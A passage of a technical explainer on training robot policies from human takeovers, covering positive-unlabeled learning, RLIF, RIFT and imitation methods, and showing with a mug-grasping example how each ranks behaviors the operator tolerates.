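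One of their algorithms infers the trainer's strategy from situations where explicit feedback has already shown the correct move. It learned the whole task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that assumed a balanced strategy and so ignored silence. A takeover log is harder to use this way because it contains no explicit approval, so someone would have to confirm separately that some runs were acceptable.

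### Training a classifier without confirmed acceptable runs

Let h be a classifier that labels each run x as unacceptable (1) or acceptable (0), and let ℓ be the loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of h is its average loss over all runs:

R(h) = π · E₁[ℓ(h(x), 1)] + (1 − π) · E₀[ℓ(h(x), 0)]

E₁ is an average over unacceptable runs and E₀ an average over acceptable ones. The interventions can stand in for the unacceptable runs, but the log has no confirmed acceptable runs from which to calculate E₀. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, describe the standard way around this. The whole log is a mixture of the two classes, so

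E_all[ℓ(h(x), 0)] = π · E₁[ℓ(h(x), 0)] + (1 − π) · E₀[ℓ(h(x), 0)]

Rearranging this for the last term and substituting it into the risk gives

R(h) = π · E₁[ℓ(h(x), 1)] + E_all[ℓ(h(x), 0)] − π · E₁[ℓ(h(x), 0)]

We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from the interventions, the whole log and the class prior. E_all covers all 1,000 runs with their flags removed, not only the 940 uninterrupted ones.

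Suppose a classifier flags 130 of the 1,000 runs as unacceptable, including 54 of the 60 interventions. With π = 0.10, the estimated risk is

0.10 × 0.10 + 0.13 − 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.05

The classifier probably finds 90 of the 100 unacceptable runs, misses 10 and wrongly flags 40 acceptable ones, which makes 50 errors. If we instead treated every uninterrupted run as acceptable, we would count 82 errors: 6 missed interventions and 76 flagged runs that nobody interrupted. About 36 of those 76 are failures that the operator missed, so we would be counting correct flags as errors.

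The estimate can go wrong when the classifier is flexible enough to memorize the data. One that flags the 60 interventions and nothing else has an estimated risk of 0 + 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04. A perfect classifier, which flags exactly the 100 unacceptable runs, has a risk of 0, so training would favor memorization. Kiryo and colleagues fix this by not letting the estimated loss on acceptable runs fall below zero:

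R̃(h) = π · E₁[ℓ(h(x), 1)] + max(0, E_all[ℓ(h(x), 0)] − π · E₁[ℓ(h(x), 0)])

They tested the change on images of handwritten digits, with 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. A neural network trained with the original estimator kept improving on the training data but not on new images. With the non-negative version, it ended with the lowest risk on new images of the methods they compared. (For training, they replace the 0-or-1 loss with a smooth one.)

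The correction removes the reward for memorizing but doesn't identify the missed failures. A classifier that flags the 60 interventions and any 40 other runs also has an estimated risk of 0. In practice, it flags the 40 that look most like interventions, and the network and its inputs determine which those are.

Using interventions to represent all unacceptable runs requires a further assumption, which Elkan and Noto formalized in 2008 and which researchers call "selected completely at random". Under it, the operator is equally likely to catch every unacceptable run, whatever its features, so the interventions are a random sample of the unacceptable runs. Bekker and Davis show that it follows that

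P(I = 1 | x) = d · P(unacceptable | x)

If the operator interrupts 30 percent of the attempts that look a certain way, and d is 0.6, then half of all attempts that look that way are unacceptable. An ordinary classifier that predicts interventions will also correctly rank runs from least to most likely to be unacceptable. This ranking by probability is easy to mistake for a ranking by quality.

### Rewards from positive-unlabeled learning

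Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, used these methods to train simulated robots, with expert demonstrations rather than interventions as the confirmed class. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behavior from the robot's and rewards the robot for behavior that the classifier labels as the expert's. As the robot improves, some of its attempts succeed, but the classifier is still trained to label them as failures, so it may rely on irrelevant details to tell them from the expert's. Xu and Denil instead treated the robot's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures.

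The experiments used a walking figure and a robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. All the methods did well at walking. At lifting, the positive-unlabeled version came close to the expert and learned faster than the adversarial baseline. At stacking, it fell short of the best possible performance but beat the baseline by a wide margin. The results depended a good deal on the class prior, here the share of successes. In the lifting task, the classifier labeled everything a failure when this value was low and everything a success when it was high. A value of 0.5 worked best.

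Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to stored data in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, with no new attempts during training and the class prior fixed at 0.5. Their method learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabeled attempts, uses it to score all the data and then trains a policy. On four simulated arm tasks, it earned 20 to 100 percent more reward than behavior cloning. On nine other control tasks, it did better on five, about as well on three and worse on one. A variant that prevented overfitting differently also did well on the arm tasks, so positive-unlabeled learning was not the only way to get the benefit.

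The prior of 0.5 worked on the arm data, but it was not a measured share, since about a quarter of the attempts were successful. It would be a poor default for a takeover log. In the 1,000-run example, it would mean that 500 runs were unacceptable and the operator caught only 12 percent of them. The non-negative estimator would then let a classifier flag 440 uninterrupted runs without penalty. Both studies measured performance by the tasks' own rewards, so neither tested whether the learned reward matched anyone's preferences between two successful attempts.

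### Surely acceptable is not the same as excellent

Suppose positive-unlabeled learning works perfectly on the mug log and finds every instance of grasp E that the operator missed. The learner can then classify A, B, C and D as acceptable and E as unacceptable. The log of the idealized operator, who never missed a failure, supports the same classification, and 24 orderings of the four acceptable grasps fit that log. Correcting for missed failures therefore identifies the acceptable grasps but doesn't rank them.

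The classifier will still give the four grasps different scores if its information is imperfect. Suppose the arm partly blocks the camera's view of grasp A, so that one in ten attempts that look like A is really E. Grasp D is in plain view, and only one in a hundred attempts that look like D is really E. An ideal classifier gives A a 0.90 probability of being acceptable and D a 0.99 probability. Both scores are correct, but they rank D above A, whereas Ana's quality values are 0.95 for A and 0.52 for D.

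A deserves a higher score than D, even though D is the safer choice. The average quality of attempts that look like A is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885, compared with about 0.52 for attempts that look like D, so Ana would rather have A even with the added risk of E.

The difference grows if the score becomes a reward. Xu and Denil use −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's output. With the scores above, grasp A gets a reward of 2.3 and grasp D gets 4.6, so a robot trained on this reward would learn to use the grasp that is easiest to recognize as acceptable. Loftin and colleagues likewise note that in their model, an action can be more likely to be correct but not more correct. A score would be informative about quality if the operator were more likely to accept better grasps, but that additional claim needs its own evidence.

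### Where a takeover differs from a diagnosis

Operators probably catch severe failures more often than mild ones, which violates the random-sample assumption. Suppose 40 of the 100 unacceptable runs are dropped mugs and the other 60 are crooked grips, and the operator catches 38 of the drops and 22 of the crooked grips. The overall detection rate is still 60 percent, but drops make up 63 percent of the interventions and only 40 percent of the unacceptable runs. Of the 40 missed failures, 38 are crooked grips.

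A learner that divides by 0.6 anyway gets both kinds of failure wrong. The operator interrupted 95 percent of the drops, so the learner estimates the probability that a drop is unacceptable as 0.95 / 0.6, or 158 percent. That value is impossible, so the error is at least easy to notice. For crooked grips, the estimate is 61 percent, which looks plausible even though all of them were unacceptable.

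Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, "selected at random", under which the detection rate can vary with the features of a run. The learner then has to know how it varies or make further assumptions. If the operator is less likely to catch failures that look more like acceptable runs, the probabilities stay in the right order, although their values are wrong. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) adds a harder case, in which labeling depends on the true probability of the class even after accounting for the features. An operator who reacts to a grinding noise that the log doesn't record might be an example. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024), in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, give a test of the random-sample assumption. It generates artificial labels that satisfy the assumption to estimate what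 values the test statistic would take if the assumption held.

The detection rate may also change over time. Participants in the Wang study missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so a single rate may be wrong for much of a long log. The class prior also changes as the robot improves.

Operators can also take over unnecessarily. They act on a prediction that the robot will fail, and taking over prevents them from finding out whether they were right. Wang and colleagues could count unnecessary corrections only because they had programmed the robot's path in advance and knew how each attempt would have ended. An ordinary log doesn't show whether the robot would have recovered, so the false alarm rate is even harder to estimate than the number of missed failures.

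Finally, an operator intervenes in response to a stretch of behavior, but the estimator needs a label for each example. Spencer and colleagues counted the 15 steps before a takeover as bad. If the trouble lasted only five steps, the other ten were acceptable behavior wrongly treated as confirmed failures.

The class prior also has to match the unit being classified. Suppose each of the 1,000 runs lasts 20 seconds and the log has five entries per second, for 100,000 entries in all. If each of the 100 unacceptable runs goes wrong for one second, 10 percent of the runs are unacceptable but only 0.5 percent of the entries are. Applying the prior for runs to single entries would put the number of bad entries at 10,000 instead of 500. Classifying whole runs avoids this mistake but counts the other 19 seconds of each unacceptable run as unacceptable.

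## See what standard training methods do with uninterrupted behavior

A robot that picks up mugs has to use some grasp, so training always produces a ranking of grasps A, B, C and D, even when the log contains no evidence for any ranking. Every method has a rule that determines the ranking in that case, although its designers rarely describe it as a rule about preferences. In Expert Intervention Learning, for instance, the ranking may depend on where training started. Other methods favor variety or repeat whatever the robot already did most often. Someone who knows the rule can predict how the robot will treat a tie and won't mistake the result for the operator's preference.

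### Learning to avoid interventions

Reinforcement learning normally needs a reward for the task. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), short for "reinforcement learning via intervention feedback", instead bases the reward on the operator's takeovers. The step just before a takeover earns −1 and every other step earns 0. A standard algorithm then optimizes for a policy that provokes as few takeovers as possible.

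Luo and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision gives a poor demonstration of driving, but the timing shows that something went wrong. In the mug example, E earns −1 and the other four grasps earn 0.

This works only if the timing of takeovers depends on quality. The gating model in *RLIF* compares the operator's action a_exp with the robot's action a, using a value function Q_ref that stands for the operator's judgment:

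P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, a_exp) > Q_ref(s, a) + δ

P(takeover | s) = 1 − β otherwise

Here δ is the shortfall the operator tolerates, and β, typically 0.95, allows for occasional lapses. The model separates judgment from skill because a person may recognize a bad grasp without being able to perform a good one by remote control. δ works like the cost of intervening in Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, so setting it to 0.45 again puts Ana's threshold at 0.50 and gives A and D the same chance of a takeover.

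Luo and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V is the true long-run value of the learned policy, and V* is the value of the best policy. V_ref and V_exp are the values of the policies that represent the operator's judgment and skill. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. ε is the share of steps in which the learned policy differs from the judgment policy or the share in which it differs from the skill policy, whichever is larger. Because the bound takes the smaller of two shortfalls, a clumsy operator with good judgment can still train a good robot.

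The bound is less informative when the operator is lenient. Suppose Ana's judgment and skill both favor A, which makes the first term zero, and the task ends after one grasp, so γ drops out. A robot that always uses D differs from her every time, so ε is 1 and the bound is 0.45, while the robot's actual shortfall is 0.43. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a policy that always picks the worst grasp Ana tolerates.

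A larger δ loosens the bound and also enlarges the set of policies that earn the maximum reward. (Luo and colleagues state in an appendix that this set shrinks as δ grows, but their proof shows that it grows.)

The experiments mostly involved strict supervision. In simulation, Luo and colleagues used programs of varying skill as experts. In a task where a one-legged figure hops forward, an expert with about 15 percent of the reference score trained a policy that scored 108 percent, while HG-DAgger with an equally weak expert reached 25 percent. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, success averaged 78 percent when takeovers depended on value and 35 percent when they came at random, so the timing of takeovers does carry information.

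But these programs allowed only a small shortfall. In practice, Luo and colleagues used a relative version of the rule, in which the expert usually took over once the robot's action was worth less than about 97 percent of the expert's own. An operator who applied that standard to the mug would take over below 0.92 and tolerate only A, so no other tolerated behavior would tie with it.

A physical arm trained with the method under human supervision learned in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimeters, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with 95 percent success. The results are impressive for a method without a task reward, but the tests recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, so a smooth insertion would have counted the same as one that scraped along the rim.

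### The set of policies that avoid interventions

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe everything that a robot could do while avoiding interventions as well as possible. Their description uses the occupancy measure, which gives the share of a policy's time that goes to each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

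d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners, usually in far more than three dimensions.

Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the operator intervenes when the robot takes action a in state s. A policy's intervention rate is then

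I(d) = Σ d(s, a) · φ(s, a)

where the sum covers every combination of state and action. The rate is linear in d, and a linear quantity reaches its minimum over a polytope on one of the faces. That face may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. Training a robot only to avoid interventions moves its policy onto this face and gives it no reason to prefer one point on the face to another.

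The mug example has one state and five actions. An occupancy measure gives the share of attempts in which the robot uses each grasp. The polytope has five corners, one for each policy that always uses the same grasp. The intervention rate equals the share of E, so its minimum is zero. The face where it is zero contains every mixture of A, B, C and D, and is a tetrahedron with those four grasps at its corners.

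Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative an operator's interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face:

max ⟨d − d′, r*⟩ over all d and d′ on the face

The angle brackets mean the difference in average reward between the two policies under the true reward function r*. If r* is Ana's quality, the best policy on the face always uses A and the worst always uses D, and the measure is 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43. The scale runs in an unexpected direction, since a larger number means less informative interventions. Here it is for the thresholds from the earlier table:

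| Threshold | Tolerated | Gap between best and worst policy on the face |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | A, B, C, D | 0.43 |
| 0.55 | A, B, C | 0.35 |
| 0.70 | A, B | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | A | 0 |
| 0.98 | none | 0.65 |

At a threshold of 0.98, Ana interrupts every grasp, so every policy has the same intervention rate and the face is the whole polytope. Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90 each settle four pairs, but the gap is 0.43 for one and 0 for the other. The gap is more useful than the number of settled pairs to someone choosing a grasp.

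Nobody can calculate the gap from the log, because the log does not contain r*. Carla's gap is 0 because she is indifferent among the four grasps, yet she produces the same flags as Ana. Pronovost and colleagues prove that any method that reaches the face loses at most the gap, compared with the best policy on the face. An engineer who has other reasons to believe that the operator's preferences among tolerated behaviors are weak can therefore stop worrying about ties.

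In longer tasks, the face also excludes some actions that nobody interrupts. For example, the operator might let the robot push the mug under a shelf, where the robot can't retrieve it without provoking a takeover. If other routes avoid a takeover altogether, no policy on the face pushes the mug there.

### A zero reward and a lander that never lands

Once the policy is on the face, something has to select a point. RLIF uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Algorithms include the bonus so that the robot keeps exploring. With a weight ω on the bonus, the best policy for the one-state mug uses each grasp in proportion to

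exp(−φ / ω)

where φ is 1 for E and 0 for the others. When ω is 0.1, E gets less than one attempt in 80,000, and A, B, C and D get a quarter each. As ω approaches zero, E disappears altogether and the even split remains.

Pronovost and colleagues prove that, in general, RLIF is equivalent in the limit of a small entropy bonus to maximum-entropy learning with a reward of zero, restricted to the actions on the face. The penalty of −1 excludes all other actions, and the remaining ones all earn 0, so the algorithm has only the entropy bonus to maximize. It therefore breaks ties by varying its actions as much as possible. The resulting even split has an average quality of 0.72 for both Ana and Ben, because the tie-breaking rule doesn't depend on either person's preferences.

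A robot trained to vary its behavior may still use some acceptable grasps more often than others. Suppose the robot also has to put the mug down, and the operator tolerates one way of doing so after grasp A but three after grasp D. If we ignore discounting, entropy is highest when the robot uses all four complete sequences equally often. The robot then uses D in three attempts out of four, because D allows more acceptable ways to put the mug down.

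A large bonus can even increase the number of takeovers. With ω at 1, the trained robot uses E in 8.4 percent of attempts. If it used E in only 5 percent before training, learning from interventions has made the robot worse.

The effect of a zero reward is easiest to see in Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft on a pad. In one experiment, Pronovost and colleagues programmed a supervisor to stop the craft when it descended too quickly near the ground. A policy can avoid being stopped by landing gently or by never going near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided interventions but didn't land. Results also varied a lot between training runs, as one would expect if the objective doesn't favor either behavior.

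Their remedy, RIFT, which also favors actions that the prior policy already preferred, landed successfully under the same supervisor.

The supervisor in this experiment was a fixed rule about speed and height. A person would probably lose patience with a craft that hovered forever, since the takeovers in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to follow stalled progress. Training only to avoid interruptions is therefore likely to go less badly with an attentive human than it did with the lander. But an operator might well tolerate the result in Half Cheetah, a simulation of a two-legged runner, where RLIF produced a figure that bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

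Late interventions also lower the success rate. With a supervisor that judged actions by their value, RLIF landed successfully 62 percent of the time when interventions were immediate and 1 percent of the time when they came 32 steps late. Pronovost and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of working out which action caused the intervention. All of their supervisors were programs, so the exact rates are weak evidence about human operators.

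Replacing entropy with a better rule doesn't solve the problem for every operator. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if the face contains at least two occupancy measures, any rule that selects one of them is suboptimal for some reward function. For example, a rule that always selects A suits Ana but not Ben. To prove the result, they take any other point on the face, find a state-action pair for which the two occupancy measures differ, and define a reward that depends only on that pair.

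### Imitating the robot's own runs

Another common approach is to treat uninterrupted behavior as a demonstration and copy it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) had people watch a simulated robot arm in a web browser and take over by moving a smartphone. The arm had to thread a rod through a ring or load a pod into a coffee machine. Both tasks have bottlenecks, such as insertion, where a small error ruins the attempt, so operators tend to take over there.

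Mandlekar and colleagues argue that discarding the robot's own actions, as HG-DAgger does, can change the policy too much between rounds and cause new mistakes. Their method, intervention-weighted regression, keeps human and robot actions in separate datasets and trains the policy to imitate equal numbers of samples from each. The robot's actions help keep the new policy close to the old one, and the extra weight on human actions teaches it to get through the bottlenecks.

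| Method | Success at threading | Success at coffee making |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention-weighted regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |
| The same without equal sampling | 74.7% | – |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| More full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |

One operator supplied the threading data, and three supplied the coffee data. The percentages come from the best saved version of each policy, which probably makes every method look somewhat better than it would in use. Still, keeping the robot's own actions and reweighting the data clearly helped the arm complete these tasks.

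The same actions can also settle a tie. Suppose a log contains 100 uninterrupted grasps from the same starting position, of which 90 are D and 10 are A. Imitation minimizes the average of −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. If p is the policy's probability of using D, the average loss is

−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.9. The robot learns to use D nine times as often as A. A policy with the opposite proportions would have a loss of 2.08 instead of 0.33, so training works against the change that Ana would like. The average quality of the 90-to-10 policy is 0.56 for Ana and 0.91 for Ben. Ben got lucky, because the proportions came from the robot's old habits and not from his preferences.

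Training here tends to reproduce the proportions of grasps in the log, and further rounds don't change that. If the robot collects its next log with the new policy, the expected share of A is again 10 percent. If each round trains only on the latest log, chance will eventually eliminate one of the two grasps, and D is nine times as likely as A to remain.

Mandlekar and colleagues train policies without randomness using a squared-error loss, which is lowest at the average of the recorded actions. If the gripper approaches at 0 degrees in grasp D and 90 degrees in grasp A, the average is 9 degrees. That angle is close to D but matches neither grasp, and nobody has checked whether the operator would tolerate it.

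The extra weight on human actions raises the share of A only where humans act. Suppose the operator takes control at the start of 20 more attempts and uses A each time. If all 120 grasps count equally, the share of A rises to 25 percent. If training samples equally from the two datasets, it rises to 55 percent. But operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the arm has already left its starting position. The log then still contains 90 instances of D and 10 of A at the starting position, and multiplying them all by the same weight doesn't change the ratio.

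Sirius, the robot-arm system of Liu and colleagues, also imitates human and robot actions with different weights, so the same argument applies wherever only the robot has acted. Peng and colleagues separately object that intervention-weighted regression doesn't suppress the actions that operators interrupted, which are also part of the robot's own data.

### Learning only from human actions

HG-DAgger's training data is the same whether the robot used D ninety times or never. The ranking of A and D therefore depends on what people did in the original demonstrations and during takeovers.

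This is a better rule if operators demonstrate the grasps they prefer, but they may not. If grasp A requires a wrist twist that is awkward to perform by remote control, Ana may demonstrate D even though she would rather the robot used A. Operators hurrying to rescue a failing grasp may also settle for the nearest safe position.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used both kinds of imitation in a large fleet project. It first trained policies on demonstrations and then on takeovers with a version of HG-DAgger that pools data from several robots. The policy outputs about one second of movement at a time, and the training set includes a segment only if a human supplied every action in it. The training set also excludes the beginning of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly.

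Another filter drops the samples with the highest loss in each training batch, after the researchers found that 5 to 10 percent had unusually high losses. A high loss means that the policy gave the human's action a low probability, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't make the action wrong. In the mug example, a policy that almost always uses D would give grasp A a very low probability, so a filter like this could discard the few examples in which Ana shows her favorite.

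The project's result with 96 robots comes from a later stage, in which the robots worked without takeovers. People only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. Training taught the model to imitate the robots' successful attempts. The success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had not supplied training data.

Imitating only successful attempts can improve the policy because it leaves out the failures. The paper proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, the average training update moves the policy in the direction that most increases its chance of success. Suppose the robot tries grasp D 90 times and grasp A 10 times, and D succeeds 80 percent of the time while A always succeeds. The successful attempts are 72 of D and 10 of A, so A's share rises from 10 to 12 percent, and it will keep rising in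 later rounds. If both grasps always succeed, the ratio stays at 90 to 10. The method can learn which grasp is more reliable, but not which one the operator finds more pleasant to watch.

This stage also gives extra weight to successful segments whose camera images and joint angles resemble those just before a failure, to give the robot more practice in situations that cause trouble. In the mug example, D might look much like E, with a similar wrist angle and only a slightly firmer hold. If every D counts twice, its share of the training data rises from 90 to about 95 percent. That may well reduce failures, but it also reinforces the wrong grasp for Ana.

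### Scores that spread backward through time

So far, each grasp in the mug log has been a complete attempt. In longer tasks, training can distinguish between behaviors that the operator left alone if they lead to different outcomes later, because in reinforcement learning an action's value depends on its consequences. Under RLIF's reward, an action k steps before the penalized step has a value of −γᵏ if the takeover is certain to follow, so earlier actions are penalized less.

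Suppose the operator tolerates both A and D, but the mug sometimes slips while the robot carries it. The operator takes over after 5 percent of D grasps and 1 percent of A grasps. If we ignore discounting, D has a value of −0.05 and A a value of −0.01, so the robot learns to prefer A. The takeovers provide evidence that can rank the two grasps, even though the operator never interrupted the grasps themselves.

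However, it is evidence about the risk of a later takeover. Ben might prefer D despite the occasional slip, because it leaves the handle facing him, but his robot would still learn to use A. The ranking also depends on the robot's later behavior. If the robot learns to carry the mug more carefully and stops dropping it, both values rise to zero and the tie returns. Two grasps that never lead to a takeover have a value of zero from the start.

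Peng and colleagues use a different scheme, called proxy value propagation, to train mobile robots. It assigns scores directly to the actions in a takeover and derives the rest from them. The score function Q aims for these targets:

| Action | Target score |
|---|---|
| The human's action during a takeover | +1 |
| The action the robot proposed at the same moment | −1 |
| Any action that was carried out | γ × the best score available in the next state |

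The robot then learns to choose actions with high scores and also to imitate the human's actions directly. All the information about preferences comes from the top two rows. (If the robot happens to propose exactly what the human does, the targets of +1 and −1 pull the same score in opposite directions and cancel out at 0.)

The formula doesn't guarantee low scores for actions that lead to a takeover. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the operator takes over in the third state of a run. In that state, the human's action scores +1 and the robot's proposal scores −1. The best available score is +1, so the robot's action in the second state scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and its action in the first state scores 0.81. In a run without a takeover, nothing fixes the scores at a positive or negative value, and zero throughout satisfies the formula. If each state had its own entry in a table and all scores started at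 zero, the actions that led to the takeover would outrank those in the uninterrupted run.

Spencer and colleagues describe a similar fork, where a learner copies the rescue but keeps taking the turn that makes it necessary. The outcome depends on the implementation. If the software scores the next state by the action the current policy would choose, and the policy still chooses the rejected action, the step before the takeover gets a score of −0.9. As the policy learns to imitate the human, that score moves toward +0.9. A neural network also spreads scores between similar situations, which may correct the problem or make it worse.

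Peng and colleagues report good results anyway. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled one within 15 minutes each, and in a driving simulation their method completed the task more often than Expert Intervention Learning with less help from the expert. But success at driving doesn't show how the method orders acceptable ways to drive. For A and D in wholly uninterrupted runs, the scores come only from the network's starting weights and any resemblance between the grasps and actions in a takeover. If D happens to look more like the way Ana moves the arm during a takeover, D will probably get the higher score.

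### Labels with two values

Some methods, such as action preference optimization (2025), fine-tune a policy from labels that mark each action as desirable or undesirable. If uninterrupted actions count as desirable and interrupted ones as undesirable, A, B, C and D all get the same label, so the labels can't be used to rank them. The ranking has to come from something else, such as the prior policy or the number of times each grasp appears in the data.

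Turning the labels into comparisons adds no information either, because pairing every desirable grasp with every undesirable one gives only the four pairs whose order the flags already determined.

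## Break ties with a prior policy or a stated cost

An engineer who has to choose between grasps A and D can bring in a belief from outside the log. Suppose three in four people who have operated similar robots preferred A. If the current operator must be either Ana or Ben, the odds that it is Ana, who prefers A, are 3 to 1 before anyone looks at the log. Bayes' rule gives the odds afterwards:

P(Ana | log) / P(Ben | log) = [P(log | Ana) / P(log | Ben)] × [P(Ana) / P(Ben)]

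The first ratio on the right is 1, because Ana and Ben would have produced the same flags. So the odds stay at 3 to 1 no matter how many silent runs there are.

It is common to reassure people who worry about priors that enough data will overwhelm them. That is true only if the data are more probable under one hypothesis than the other. Two engineers who start with odds of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 on whether D is better than E will agree as soon as they see the flags. If they start with the same odds on A and D, they will disagree forever. (If the candidates include operators who would reject D, the first silent run with D rules those operators out, which can shift the odds once. Later runs don't shift them again.)

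A prior can still be worth using. At odds of 3 to 1, grasp A has an expected quality of 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.52 = 0.84, and D has 0.63. The robot should therefore use A. But the ranking comes entirely from the survey of earlier operators, and if the survey was wrong about this operator, no number of uninterrupted runs will correct the ranking.

### A penalty for leaving the prior policy

RIFT, or residual intervention fine-tuning, takes its belief from the prior policy, which is the robot's policy before it learns from interventions. Pronovost and colleagues train the robot to maximize

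J(π) = E Σₜ γᵗ · [−φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Here φ is the probability of an intervention, π₀ is the prior policy and ω sets the strength of the penalty for leaving it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choices in a state are from the old one's:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₐ π(a | s) · log[π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)]

It is zero if the policies are identical and large if the new policy often does something the old one rarely did.

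A prior policy might use A in 10 percent of attempts, B in 15, C in 20, D in 40 and E in 15. It would use D four times as often as A, perhaps because D was easier to demonstrate.

| Policy | Takeovers | KL penalty | Average quality for Ana | Average quality for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 15% | 0 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Always A | 0% | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Always D | 0% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
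| Even split of A to D | 0% | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Prior policy without E | 0% | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The last four policies all avoid takeovers, and the last one has the smallest penalty. With a small ω, RIFT therefore removes E and leaves the other grasps in their old proportions, so the robot still uses D four times as often as A. Ana is better off than before training but worse off than with the even split that RLIF would have produced. If the deployed robot always takes its most probable action, it will use D every time, the worst grasp she tolerates.

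Even here, RIFT has an advantage over an entropy bonus. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, for any ω, their penalty produces an intervention rate no higher than the prior policy's. In the earlier example, where a large entropy bonus raised the share of E from 5 to 8.4 percent, RIFT with the same ω would lower it to 1.9 percent.

For a task with one step, the best policy under this objective is

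π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a) / ω)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which is about language models, points out that solutions of this form apply Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. The exponential is 1 for both A and D, so the prior policy's 4 to 1 odds in favor of D don't change, just as the engineer's odds didn't.

### Residual Q-learning and the reward it implies

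In longer tasks, RIFT uses a method called residual Q-learning. It starts from an existing policy and adds a second reward, the residual. As *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) explains, it doesn't need to know the reward behind the existing policy, which helps because a policy that learned from demonstrations may never have had an explicit one. RIFT uses RLIF's penalty of −1 for an intervention as the residual. (*MEReQ* (2024) also builds on residual Q-learning, but infers the residual reward from the interventions.) The algorithm learns how much the residual changes the long-run value of each action:

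Q_R(s, a) = −φ(s, a) + γ · E[ω · log Σ π₀(a′ | s′) · exp(Q_R(s′, a′) / ω)]

The sum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The new policy is the prior policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(Q_R / ω) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

This formula can reduce the weight of an uninterrupted action if the prior policy tends to make bad movements after it. Suppose the prior policy uses A and D equally often, and makes a bad movement half the time after A but never after D. With a small ω and no discounting, the multiplier is ½ for A and 1 for D, so the new policy uses D twice as often as A, even though the retrained robot has learned to avoid the bad movement.

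Pronovost and colleagues' main theorem shows that, as ω approaches zero, RIFT becomes equivalent to maximum-entropy learning restricted to intervention-free behaviors, with log π₀(a | s) as the reward for choosing among them. The KL penalty equals the negative entropy of π minus the average of log π₀, so minimizing the penalty maximizes entropy plus the average of log π₀. RLIF is the special case in which the prior policy is uniform, so log π₀ is the same for every action and gives no reason to choose one over another.

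In the mug example, the robot uses the log-probability of each behavior under its prior policy as a reward. A gets log 0.10 = −2.30 and D gets log 0.40 = −0.92, so this reward favors D.

Another result is that if log π₀ is within ε of the true reward for every intervention-free action, the chosen policy loses at most 2ε + log |A| in average reward, where |A| is the number of actions. For five grasps, log |A| is 1.61, which is more than the range of quality from 0 to 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the mug.

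### How well the prior policy worked in simulation

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT on Lunar Lander, Half Cheetah and Bipedal Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. In each environment, they trained an optimal policy with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. This policy served as the supervisor, stopping the robot whenever an action's value fell more than a threshold B below that of the best available action. They also used demonstrations from the optimal policy to train prior policies of varying ability.

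RIFT did better than RLIF across the environments, thresholds and prior policies. The gap was widest when the supervisor was lenient and the prior policy was good, as the theory predicts. In the lander, B ranged from 1 for a strict supervisor to 5 for a lenient one.

Late interventions, which hurt RLIF badly in the lander, made almost no difference to RIFT. The table gives success rates with 95 percent confidence intervals.

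| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% ± 16 | 99% ± 0 |
| 4 | 46% ± 21 | 99% ± 0 |
| 8 | 27% ± 25 | 100% ± 0 |
| 12 | 44% ± 19 | 99% ± 1 |
| 16 | 39% ± 20 | 99% ± 0 |
| 20 | 35% ± 27 | 99% ± 0 |
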